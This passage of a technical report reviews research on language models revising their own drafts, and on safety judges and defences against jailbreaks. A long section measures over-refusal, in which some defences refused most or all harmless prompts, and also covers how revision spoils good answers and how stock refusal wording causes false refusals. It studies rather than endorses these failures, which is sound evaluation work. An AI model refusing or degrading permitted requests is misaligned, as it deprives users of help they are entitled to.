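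So far, models have had to find an error before fixing it, but a model that rewrites every draft doesn't have to judge the draft first. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that small models could avoid a stereotyped answer without being able to identify the stereotype. In one of their questions, Mark and Margaret see a child crying alone, and the model must say which of them lacks empathy. The text gives no information about this, so the right choice is "not answerable".

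The correction prompt asked the model to make sure its answer was unbiased. The diagnosis prompt asked whether a completed sentence, such as one saying that Mark lacked empathy, contained a stereotype about men. When the model corrected a case successfully, it also diagnosed it correctly 66.6% of the time for gender, 64.9% for age and 63.2% for nationality. The diagnosis was a yes-or-no question, so these rates aren't far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

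Training diagnosis and correction together didn't reliably help. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on short passages that gave the situation, the biased answer and a statement that it was a stereotype. Diagnosis of age stereotypes improved from 61.1% to 68.7%, but correction fell from 84.1% to 64.9%. For nationality stereotypes, correction improved slightly but diagnosis got worse.

This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models revised harmful drafts nearly as well without a critique. But the test makes correction unusually easy. None of the questions includes the information needed to answer it, so a model can succeed by choosing "not answerable" whenever the prompt mentions bias. A model with that habit would answer wrongly when the text identifies who behaved badly. The correction prompt printed in the paper also contains no earlier answer, so the experiment tests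 the effect of a warning more than the revision of a draft.

### Review by current models

Most of the evidence against self-correction comes from models that are now old. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 more recent models on design decisions for the computer systems that run language models. The model had to choose the best of four designs using a simulator, a program that predicts how each would perform. The researchers had secretly changed one calculation in the simulator. In one problem, it ignored that several processors share a network connection. The change altered the predictions in every problem but altered which design was best in only half of them, so the model had to notice the flaw and also work out whether it changed which design was best.

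After its first choice, the model was asked to review it and name any limitation of the simulator that affected the decision. It got no new evidence and no hint about whether its choice was right. Each model made 174 attempts, three at each of 58 problems. The table shows eight of the 13 models.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong choices corrected | Right choices spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
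| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 of 21 | 1 of 153 | 166 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 137 | 14 of 37 | 1 of 137 | 150 |
| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 23 of 72 | 9 of 102 | 116 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 21 of 79 | 2 of 95 | 114 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94 | 20 of 80 | 4 of 94 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 of 85 | 10 of 89 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 of 85 | 15 of 89 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 0 of 87 | 1 of 87 | 86 |

Twelve of the 13 models did better after review. Across all the models, review corrected 179 wrong choices and made 50 correct ones wrong. In Huang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, every model lost accuracy. The gains varied widely. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 choices but made 15 correct ones wrong, while GPT-6 Astra corrected two-thirds of its errors and introduced almost no new ones.

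Besides asking the models to think again, the review turn directed them to the simulator's limitations and let them open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered code before its first choice in 4% of conversations, but had read it in 80% by the end of the review. Some of its improvement therefore came from evidence it hadn't looked at before. This explanation works less well for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which read the altered code before their first choice every time. But Hwang and colleagues didn't compare review with a fresh second attempt, so the extra computation could account for part of those two models' gains as well.

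About a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the altered calculation still chose the wrong design. Some kept a recommendation that the alteration had made invalid, and others abandoned one that was still valid.

In a separate test, Hwang and colleagues told three models to check the simulator's code against the description of the system before choosing. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the flaw in 166 of 174 attempts, up from 112, but its correct choices after review rose from 110 to 119. It made 25 more correct choices when the flaw changed which design was best, but 16 fewer when the flaw didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna identified the flaw 41 more times but made three fewer correct choices. The instruction implied that something was wrong with the simulator, which may have made both models too ready to reject its results.

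## When revision spoils good answers, and rules for when to revise

In the accounting formula, revision spoils a share fb of the good drafts, where f is the fraction the judge wrongly flags and b is the fraction of those that the rewrite breaks. A developer can lower f with a judge that raises fewer false alarms, or lower b by letting the system keep the original draft when the rewrite is bad.

### Feedback from a judge that lacks the facts

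In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), three researchers at the company Hosho varied what the judge could see. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't settle the question. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

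A more expensive judge didn't make up for the missing passages. In another test, three judges decided whether source documents supported each of 1,100 claims. The researchers averaged the detection rate with the share of good claims that the judge passed, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the three, costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest.

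The researchers then sent the judge's complaints to the model that had written the draft, which revised it once. If the judge had no complaint, the draft stayed as it was. There were three tests:

- In the instruction-following test, 1,080 answers had to meet 1,664 requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. The uninformed judge saw the answer but not the instruction.
- In the question-answering test, with 300 questions, the uninformed judge saw the question and the answer but not the source text.
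- In the test of 300 school mathematics problems, the uninformed judge saw the worked solution but not the problem.

The informed judge also saw the missing material. Both judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash. The revisers were small open models. All three tests used Llama-3.1-8B, and the first also used Qwen3-14B. Two other versions used no judge. In one, the model received only an instruction to revise. In the other, a program found the real failures and reported them to the model.

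| Feedback | Requirements met | Questions right | Mathematics problems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts, before feedback | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Instruction to revise, nothing more | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Program that reports real failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first test, the uninformed judge's feedback led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 that the drafts had met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331. It hadn't mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while editing something else. When told only to revise, the models fixed 98 requirements and broke 56.

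More rounds of feedback from the uninformed judge made the answers worse. On a subset of 300 answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. With the informed judge's feedback, the share rose by 4.8 points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third.

A judge is likely to give bad advice when it doesn't know what the user asked for, so the researchers also tried a more realistic version. In it, the judge saw the user's request but not the format and length requirements, which a developer might have put in a separate system prompt. The models fixed 28 requirements they had missed but broke 66 they had met, and the share met fell by 8 points. In the question-answering test, the score fell by 3.7 points even though the judge saw the question. Telling the models to revise without any judge lowered the score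 by 3.0 points, so most of that loss may have come from revision itself.

### How accurate the flags have to be

The instruction to revise did the most damage in mathematics, where Llama-3.1-8B spoiled 69 of the 265 correct solutions, as mentioned earlier. The net change in the score implies that it corrected 11 of the 35 wrong ones. The same instruction had improved answers on instruction-following tasks.

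The researchers offer the interpretation that a model can check a format requirement by rereading the instruction, but has nothing further to consult after finishing a calculation. This explanation is incomplete because the model could still have reworked the problem, but the accounting formula shows why the two results differ so much.

Let p be the share of flagged drafts that really are faulty. Revision corrects a share pr of the flagged drafts and spoils a share (1 − p)b, so it raises accuracy only if

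p > b / (b + r).

This is the earlier break-even condition, rewritten in terms of how often a flag is right. In mathematics, b was 26% and r was 31%, so revision would help only if at least 45% of the revised solutions were wrong. The instruction to revise applied to every solution, but only 12% were wrong. In the instruction-following test, the models broke about 4% of the requirements they had met and fixed about 37% of those they had missed, so the threshold was about 10%. About 16% of the requirements were unmet, so revising everything helped. The threshold is only a rough guide, because b and r change with the feedback the reviser receives.

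In mathematics, only 14% of the uninformed judge's complaints and 20% of the informed judge's pointed to a real fault. Although the informed judge could see the problem, its feedback spoiled more solutions (29) than it corrected (23).

Mathematics scores rose from 88% to 91% when the feedback came from the answer key. A program checked each answer against the key and flagged the wrong ones for Llama to revise, without revealing the correct answers. Revision therefore spoiled no correct answers, but Llama fixed only nine of its 35 errors, even with every error flagged.

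Feedback from a better judge raised scores more than feedback from the answer key. The researchers repeated the tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. When Haiku had the missing material, its feedback raised the mathematics score by 5.7 points and the question-answering score by 15.7, compared with 3.0 and 4.7 for the answer key. Haiku could describe the fault, which the program didn't do in these two tests. Without the missing material, Haiku's feedback lowered the scores in all three tests, as Gemini's had. The researchers ran this comparison three times, and the same scores rose and fell each time.

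The general claim that accurate complaints matter more than numerous ones deserves some caution. The researchers wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their own standard. They made this claim after one of those predictions failed, although it then held in the other two tests. The revisers were also small models. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra spoiled almost none of its correct choices, and at that rate nearly any judge would clear the threshold.

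### Free-text and multiple-choice answers

The format of the answer also affects how often a model changes it. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions with and without a list of options. One set was about what a pronoun refers to, and the other was factual questions that invite a popular misconception. After the first answer, the model reviewed its previous responses and answered again, five times in all. The prompt didn't suggest that anything was wrong.

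The averages below cover all six models and three prompting styles, and are calculated from the published scores.

| Questions | Format | First answer | After one review | After five reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Free text | 21.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Pronouns | Multiple choice | 36.3% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Misconceptions | Free text | 73.5% | 71.3% | 71.7% |
| Misconceptions | Multiple choice | 57.0% | 59.5% | 61.1% |

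Rahmani and colleagues report that free-text answers changed often. Early reviews corrected many errors, but later ones increasingly spoiled right answers as the model drifted away from the question. Multiple-choice answers changed much less. The models kept right answers but seldom switched from a wrong option to the right one. In this report's notation, the products dr and fb were both higher for free text.

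In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked which church all Mexicans belong to. It first answered the Roman Catholic Church in both free text and multiple choice. It corrected the free-text answer at the first review. In multiple choice, it switched to another wrong option, that 95% of Mexicans are Catholic, and kept that answer until the fifth review.

The average scores only partly fit this account. Free text should gain most from the first review, but on the misconception questions its average score fell by two points, and the only sizeable gain in the table was in multiple choice. Individual models' scores changed much more than the averages. With the plainest prompt, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 81.1% to 68.4% on the misconception questions in free text, while Llama-3.1-8B rose from 52.6% to 64.2% in multiple choice.

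Starting accuracy probably explains part of this. On the misconception questions, free text began with nearly three right answers for every wrong one, while multiple choice began with 1.3. Even if revision spoiled right answers and fixed wrong ones at the same rates in both formats, the net effect on accuracy would be worse for free text. The grading differed too. Software matched the multiple-choice answers to the key, but a language model graded the free-text ones, and it may have marked some answers differently just because the wording had changed.

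Extra rounds made little difference in either format. No average in the table moved by more than 1.6 points between the first review and the fifth. The models were small or are now old, so these effect sizes may not carry over to current models.

### What a gate saves

When drafts are already good, gated revision avoids most of the risk of spoiling them, and it takes less compute. Bell and colleagues compared Reflect, their gated method, with a version of Self-Refine that they had adapted to work from a constitution. GPT-4.1-Mini wrote and revised the answers under two constitutions. One was the twelve unusual principles, which its drafts often broke, and the other was honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which they nearly always met.

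| Constitution | Method | Average tokens | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve unusual principles | Draft only | 742 | 7.7% |
| Twelve unusual principles | Reflect | 3,717 | 3.5% |
| Twelve unusual principles | Adapted Self-Refine, one round | 7,277 | 1.8% |
| Twelve unusual principles | Adapted Self-Refine, all rounds | 20,744 | 1.4% |
| Honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness | Draft only | 159 | 0.27% |
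| Honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness | Reflect | 591 | 0.20% |
| Honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness | Adapted Self-Refine, one round | 4,502 | 0.60% |
| Honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness | Adapted Self-Refine, all rounds | 9,267 | 0.53% |

On the unusual principles, one round of adapted Self-Refine used about twice as many tokens as Reflect and left about half as many violations. Bell and colleagues call the violation rates comparable, which understates Self-Refine's advantage. If the test used 500 prompts, as their main experiments did, each method received 6,000 ratings, with about 207 violations for Reflect and 110 for Self-Refine. A developer who cared about these principles might well pay for the extra tokens. The remaining rounds nearly tripled Self-Refine's token use and removed only about 26 more violations.

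On honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, violations rose from 0.27% in the drafts to 0.60% after Self-Refine. If this test also used 500 prompts, that corresponds to four violations in the drafts and nine after Self-Refine, compared with three after Reflect. If Self-Refine and Reflect were equally likely to produce each violation, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time. The result agrees with the idea that revision mostly adds faults when there are few to remove, but there are too few violations to establish it.

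The evidence for a difference in token use is much stronger. Self-Refine used 7.6 times as many tokens as Reflect on these three principles, because Reflect accepted most drafts after generating a short list of scores.

Adapted Self-Refine also leaves some drafts alone, so the comparison isn't strictly between gated and unconditional revision. It revised 60% more answers under the unusual principles than under the other three, so it revised at most 62.5% of answers under those three. The methods also use different prompts, and either difference could account for the results. Bell and colleagues didn't vary Reflect's threshold, so the table can't show whether a stricter one would have caught the violations that Self-Refine removed. They do report that Reflect's self-evaluation tends to flag drafts that the outside judge would have passed, so its gate already sends some good drafts to revision.

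### Letting the old draft compete

A gate makes its decision before anyone has seen the rewrite. SHL0MS (2026), in *Autoreason*, moves the decision to afterwards and lets the old draft compete with its replacements. Each pass has four steps:

1. A critic lists problems in the current draft without suggesting fixes.
2. A second call to the model revises the draft in response.
3. A third call combines the best parts of the draft and the revision into another version.
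4. Three judges rank all three versions without knowing which is which. A first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. The version with the most points becomes the current draft, and the old draft wins ties.

The process stops when the old draft wins twice in a row. Each call starts without the history of the others, so the judges haven't seen the criticism and aren't told to find fault.

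Claude Sonnet 4 used Autoreason on five writing tasks, including a remote work policy and an incident response plan. Seven model judges compared the results with those of simpler loops that always accept the revision. After one pass, plain critique-and-revise averaged 28.4 points out of 35 and Autoreason averaged 22.2. After the simpler loops had run for 15 passes and Autoreason had run until it stopped, Autoreason led 27.8 to 22.4. Critique-and-revise still won two of the five tasks, both with concrete technical requirements.

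Autoreason's advantage depended on the strength of the model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it received the maximum score on three writing tasks, while the simpler loops left the text worse than the first draft. Llama 8B gained little because it was too weak to write versions that differed meaningfully. SHL0MS found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of these models, was strong enough for simple methods to work.

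The programming results are better evidence, because hidden tests scored the programs and no judge's taste was involved. They cover 150 competition problems:

| Model | Autoreason | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 31% for the best of six attempts; critique-and-revise did worse than a single attempt |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 60% for every other strategy |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 73% for a single attempt |

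SHL0MS concludes that the method helps most when a model can write good alternatives but can't reliably choose between them. The Haiku results fit this well. The Sonnet 4.6 result fits less well, because Sonnet 4.6 is stronger than Haiku 4.5 and still gained four points, though that is only about six of 150 problems.

Autoreason uses about six calls per pass and roughly 60 to 150 per writing task, compared with about 15 per task for the simpler loops. Part of its advantage in the writing tasks may come from this extra computation. The comparison with six attempts at each programming problem doesn't have this weakness, because it used equal computation.

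### Rules for when to revise

The decision to revise should depend on how often the judge's flags are right. A developer can estimate p, b and r by running the judge and the reviser on drafts of known quality, and should revise only if p is above b/(b + r). The calculation can also give spoiled answers more weight, as Zhang proposes. If spoiling an answer is five times as bad as failing to correct one, 5b replaces b, and the threshold for Llama's mathematics rises from 45% to 81%. When p is below the threshold, requiring more serious complaints before revising has limited benefit. In the instruction-following test, acting on only the uninformed judge's most serious complaint reduced the loss from 10.1 points to 3.8, which was still worse than not revising.

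Letting the model keep its draft protects good answers that the judge has flagged by mistake. This works best when the judge compares the draft with the finished rewrite, sees the two in random order, and keeps the draft if they tie. The judge must still be able to tell which version is better. Jiang and colleagues' models preferred their own rewrites only about half the time, and a judge like that would keep or replace drafts almost at random. Developers can also train a model to choose between keeping and revising.

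For most tasks, one round is a sensible limit. Longer runs need a stopping rule, and SHL0MS compared several across 17 runs. Stopping after the old draft's first win was too early by one measure, since a later version replaced that draft in 94% of runs. Every run finished when the rule required two wins in a row, but requiring three doubled the cost and left 24% of runs unfinished. Later versions also aren't always better. In one writing task, six of seven judges preferred the draft at the two-win stopping point to the draft from ten passes later.

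The judge and the reviser also need evidence to consult, usually the user's request, the developer's instructions and any source text, but they don't need all of it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge that saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the text, found 98% as many errors as one that saw everything, with slightly more false alarms. Asking the judge to cite a numbered sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms by 14%.

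A reference answer is a riskier form of evidence. On questions with one right answer, it helped the judge more than the source did. On news summaries, giving the judge a correct summary along with the original article raised false alarms from 31% to 70%, apparently because the judge objected to true statements that the correct summary had left out. The shopkeeper's question has many good answers, so a judge comparing the draft with a single approved list would probably make the same mistake.

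## How each design treats harmless requests

When the judge wrongly flags the shopkeeper's list of methods, a judge-only system withholds it. Adding an explanation at best prompts a second try with more context. A system that revises may also refuse, remove some or all of the methods, or leave the answer almost unchanged.

With the same judge, gated revision will usually produce fewer refusals than withholding. But counting only refusals understates the harm revision does, because some revised answers are no longer useful even though they aren't refusals. Suppose a judge flags 10% of good drafts, and the reviser turns 20% of those into refusals and removes the useful content from another 30%. Withholding refuses 10% of the good drafts. Revision refuses 2% and ruins another 3%, which a count of refusals misses.

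A test may miss the other 3%, depending on its scoring rule. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a stricter rule than most. Its judge, a language model, separates real compliance from *pseudo-compliance*, which covers partial refusals and overly cautious answers. The table applies this rule and two older ones to the shopkeeper's case.

| What the shopkeeper receives | Search for refusal phrases | XSTest's manual sorting | Kim and Kim's judge |
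|---|---|---|---|
| A notice that the system can't help | Refusal | Full refusal | Refusal |
| An apology, then two of the methods | Refusal | Partial refusal | Pseudo-compliance |
| Advice about cameras, no methods | Compliance | Full refusal | Probably pseudo-compliance |
| Three of the five methods among many warnings | Compliance | Full compliance | Probably pseudo-compliance |
| Three of the five methods | Compliance | Full compliance | Probably compliance |

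None of the three rules reliably detects the last case. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare the revision with the draft or grade how useful the revision is.

Revision can also improve responses to harmless requests. If the draft wrongly refuses the shopkeeper's request and the constitution has a principle against needless refusals, the reviser can write the missing answer, whereas a judge-only system can at best trigger another draft.

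### Counting both kinds of error

*LLM Improvement for Jailbreak Defense* (Panda, Nizar and Wick, 2024) proposed comparing defences against harmful requests in the same way as binary classifiers, which sort cases into two groups. Each defence has two error rates, the share of attacks that succeed and the share of harmless prompts that the system refuses.

Panda and colleagues' defences improve a model's replies without any training. In self-improvement, the original model improves its own replies, and in external improvement, another model does. Both methods can use either instructions alone or worked examples. In tests on Llama-2 models, self-improvement lowered the success rate of one kind of attack from 46% to zero. They report little over-refusal and little loss in general instruction-following, while some existing defences refused up to 100% of harmless prompts.

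The fall to zero applies to one attack on models that are now old. The 100% figure matters more because it shows how badly a defence can do on the error rate that most evaluations ignored.

Later comparisons confirm the problem but differ on which defences cause it. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) tested seven defences on seven models and found that most of those that altered the prompt or retrained the model greatly increased false refusals. A filter that blocks improbable-looking text did not, because the harmless test prompts contained no such text. But in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), the same kind of filter refused a very large share of safe prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of ordinary conversations. The studies used different prompts and perhaps different cut-offs, which may explain why their results differ.

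*When LLM Defenses Backfire* covers Self-Exam, in which a model examines its own answer, and Self-Defend, which adds a separate check. Both often refused safe prompts. With a Gemma model, Self-Defend fully refused more than half of XSTest's safe prompts in some tests. Over-refusal was consistently worse on XSTest than on Open Assistant.

### Judging the request or the answer

A judge that reads only the request has to guess what the answer will contain. *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters, using 927 French sentences that three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2-3B) had all translated into English. The models should have declined the 445 that contained offensive language. The other 482 were harmless. In this judge-only design, each model then reviewed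 the translations and decided which to block.

When GPT-4o-mini saw the translations, it blocked 75.8% of the unsafe ones and kept 97.8% of the safe ones, wrongly blocking about 11. When it saw only the French sentence, it caught unsafe material about equally well but kept only 82.9% of the safe translations, wrongly blocking about 82.

The advantage didn't extend to all the models. Gemini did better when it was given only the request. When it reviewed its answers, it kept nearly all the safe ones but blocked only 36.3% of the unsafe ones. Llama blocked more safe translations without catching many more unsafe ones. GPT-4o-mini also wrongly blocked more safe translations when it judged other models' work, keeping 82.1% of those from Gemini and Llama.

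The 97.8% is probably too high, because it comes from the best of seven review prompts. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 86.8% depending on the prompt. Nearly half the test sentences were unsafe, a much higher share than in ordinary use. If one request in 100 were unsafe, a judge with these rates would block about 76 unsafe answers and 218 safe ones out of every 10,000, so roughly three in four blocked answers would be safe.

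### Answering first, then checking

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, train a model to consult its own answer before it decides whether to refuse. Their method, Answer-Then-Check, has the model write three things in order:

1. A summary, in one to five sentences, of the answer it would naturally give, even to a harmful request.
2. An analysis of whether that summary breaks a safety policy.
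3. A full answer if the summary passes, or a refusal if it doesn't.

The user sees only the third part. Cao and colleagues argue that a request can hide a harmful purpose that the answer tends to reveal. The method is closest to judging with an explanation, with the reasons given before the verdict. The model writes the full answer after checking only a summary, so any details the summary left out go unchecked.

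The training data contain 80,426 examples. Of these, 56% are harmless requests, including 16,179 plain ones and 29,072 that imitate the form of an attack. The rest are harmful, with 12,412 plain requests and 22,763 disguised ones. For each harmful request, a language model received the policy that the answer broke and wrote an analysis explaining the breach. For each harmless one, it received the full list of unsafe categories and explained why the answer fell under none of them. The researchers then removed examples in which the analysis contradicted its own conclusion.

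Cao and colleagues compared the trained models with other defences on the same tests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The safety column uses a classifier from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, because they had used Llama Guard, another classifier, to select training data and give rewards. The XSTest counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered, three test sets | XSTest safe prompts refused | Mathematics, coding and knowledge |
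|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.3% | 93.3% | 16 of 250 | 61.9% |
| Llama Guard as a filter | 87.1% | 92.5% | 16 of 250 | 61.6% |
| STAIR-DPO | 94.6% | 77.0% | 90 of 250 | 61.4% |
| WJ-SFT | 84.9% | 92.3% | 13 of 250 | 54.5% |
| Answer-Then-Check | 95.8% | 95.0% | 7 of 250 | 59.8% |
| Answer-Then-Check with reinforcement learning | 99.6% | 96.8% | 2 of 250 | 57.6% |

The Llama Guard filter, a judge-only system, had very little adverse effect on harmless requests. It left the number of refusals on XSTest unchanged and lowered the average across the three sets by less than a point. But it could not reverse the model's refusals of 16 prompts. Answer-Then-Check reduced that number by retraining the model.

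Cao and colleagues also tested GuardReasoner, a filter that reasons before giving its verdict. It answered 93.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 93.6% for Llama Guard. It was also slightly worse at stopping harmful replies on the two kinds of disguised request where they report results for both filters. The filters are different models with different training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

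A model trained to reason about safety can still refuse harmless requests. STAIR-DPO, which uses reasoning, refused more than a third of XSTest's safe prompts. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025), which trains models to reflect on safety as they reason, reports that its training could increase over-refusal.

The mix of training examples doesn't fully explain the good results of Answer-Then-Check either. WJ-SFT was trained on 262,000 examples covering the same four types of request, and it answered fewer harmless requests than the original model did. A closer comparison is with Deliberative Alignment, an OpenAI method in which the model reasons about policy without first summarising an answer. Cao and colleagues trained their own version of it. Both methods answered 97.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. On OKTest, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Answer-Then-Check answered 88.7% and Deliberative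 Alignment 87.7%. This is weak evidence that answering first reduces over-refusal more than reasoning about the request alone. Answering first had a clearer advantage in safety, with 93.3% safe replies against 90.0% on two kinds of disguised request.

Cao and colleagues say that the method maintains general reasoning ability, but the average score on the three reasoning tests fell modestly, by 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning increased Llama's drop to 4.3 points but reduced Qwen's to 1.9. That stage rewarded the model for answering harmless requests, as well as for safe summaries and safe final answers.

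The extra writing also takes time. On mathematics problems, the Qwen model took 77 seconds with Answer-Then-Check and 58 without it. An adaptive version, whose training data included 1,000 ordinary requests with direct answers, learned to skip the check on normal questions and took 62 seconds.

Some requests call for something between a full answer and a refusal. A person who asks about self-harm may need support, and a curt refusal could make things worse. Cao and colleagues trained models on data that included 524 self-harm examples paired with supportive replies instead of refusals. In a test on 153 requests, two model judges preferred the trained models' replies to a plain refusal in 88% to 95% of cases, and to the output of a system with the Llama Guard filter in 70% to 83%. Both judges had helped write the training data, so they may have favoured its style.

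### Checking while the model writes

A judge can also interrupt an unfinished draft. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) describes a method called Progressive Self-Reflection. After every 32 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words), the software prompts the model to classify the text so far as harmless or harmful and compares the probabilities of those two words. If "harmful" is more likely, the software deletes everything after the last checkpoint that passed. The model then continues from there, or the system gives a safe reply.

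The researchers varied the maximum number of checks. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first results column gives the share of harmful replies on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and the last gives word overlap with a reference summary.

| Maximum checks | Harmful replies | School mathematics | General knowledge | Chat summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 79.8% | 60.8% | 31.5 |
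| 1 | 11.1% | 79.3% | 60.9% | 31.7 |
| 2 | 9.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% | 31.3 |
| 4 | 7.3% | 78.8% | 60.0% | 31.5 |
| 8 | 6.6% | 81.7% | 60.9% | 31.9 |
| No limit | 5.9% | 80.7% | 61.2% | 31.7 |

The first check accounts for most of the improvement in safety. Later checks mattered more on a harder set of harmful requests, where the share of harmful replies fell from 85.2% with one check to 46.2% with no limit on the number of checks.

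Performance on the harmless tasks hardly changed, and Phan and colleagues attribute the differences to chance. However, these tasks are a weak test of over-refusal because arithmetic problems and summaries of text-message chats look nothing like harmful requests. The shopkeeper's question is much harder. Phan and colleagues give an example of their method stopping a guide to stealing from a store, and the first 32 tokens of a list of shoplifting methods could look very similar to that guide. Any sentences on how to spot a thief might come too late to affect the first check.

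More checks also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged a harmless text with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks would be

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With a false-alarm rate of f = 1% per check, eight checks would interrupt 7.7% of harmless answers. The real figure would probably be lower, because successive checks cover much of the same text and their results would tend to match. A false alarm doesn't always cause a refusal. The model may instead give a different but still useful answer, or a less fluent one, and counting refusals would miss both. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the two-word verdict may misclassify harmless text and lead to unnecessary rewriting.

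To save time, a small network predicts how many checks each request needs. With this predictor, 8% of the Llama model's replies on a separate test were harmful, and the model took 4,000 seconds to write a set of harmless chat summaries. With one fixed check per answer, 10% of replies were harmful and the summaries took 4,822 seconds. The predictor's training data contrasted harmful requests with mathematics and science questions, so it may assign extra checks to harmless requests that sound harmful, which are the most likely to trigger false alarms.

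### Training on reasons without the refusal

Refusals in training data usually begin with a stock sentence, such as an apology for being unable to help, and then give a reason. Kim and Kim tested what models learn from each part. They took 256 harmful requests with refusals and prepared three versions of each refusal: the stock sentence alone, the reason alone, and both. For a request to blow up a house, the reason-only version states that this is illegal and dangerous, but not that the model can't help. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and trained four small models on these mixtures, none of which had been taught to follow instructions before.

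The table shows two of the four models. False refusals include pseudo-compliance. The last column is the share of requests that the model followed in MaliciousInstruct, one of two sets of plainly harmful requests.

| Model | Training responses | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OKTest | Harmful requests followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement only | 52% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement and reason | 61% | 59% | 2% |
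| Llama-3.1-8B | Reason only | 29% | 40% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reason only, naming the requested act | 20% | 28% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement only | 44% | 47% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement and reason | 51% | 45% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Reason only | 25% | 23% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | Reason only, naming the requested act | 17% | 15% | 8% |

Adding a reason to the stock refusal made false refusals more common in three of the four comparisons. Removing the stock refusal made them less common. Reasons that named the requested act reduced them further, perhaps because they tied the refusal to a particular harm.

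Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable across the versions. That is fair for disguised requests, where the Llama model complied with 20% after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on both parts. But on MaliciousInstruct, removing the statement raised compliance from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. The increase is small compared with the fall in false refusals, but it matters if a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

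These figures can't be ranked against Cao and colleagues' results, although both studies used XSTest and a version of Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between false-refusal rates of 29% and 3% may partly reflect differences in training and scoring. Kim and Kim started with a model that had not learned to follow instructions and trained it on 1,280 examples, while Cao and colleagues started with a finished assistant and used over 80,000. Kim and Kim also counted overly cautious answers as failures. The translation study and Progressive Self-Reflection measured harmless performance on other tasks, so their scores can't be ranked with these either.

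Reasons alone also worked better without training. When Kim and Kim put two example refusals in the prompt, the Llama model falsely refused 19% of XSTest's safe prompts if the examples contained only reasons, and 48% if they contained both parts.

Repeated wording seems to cause many of the false refusals. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason raised Llama's false refusals on XSTest from 29% to 56%, although the phrase is not a refusal. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of a single stock one lowered them from 61% to 45%. If a judge-and-revise system produces training data in which every refusal opens with the same sentence, the trained model may learn to associate that sentence with alarming words.

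Kim and Kim tested this association by adding the refusal statement only to training responses for requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "steal", compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 64% to 52%. Compliance also fell for each of the other four words when it was the chosen one. They report that performance on the other words stayed comparable, but the effect can spread to a word that wasn't chosen. Compliance with harmless requests about money fell from 60% to 42% when the statement appeared only with "drug", "kill", "steal" or "shoot".

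## Training a model to check and revise, and the penalties used

Most of the results so far come from prompting models that were not trained to revise. Those models often missed their own errors, and many made good answers worse when told to check them. Several groups have tried to fix these weaknesses through training, mainly with reinforcement learning, where developers can reward a model for correcting an answer and penalize it for making one worse.

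### Why imitating corrections failed

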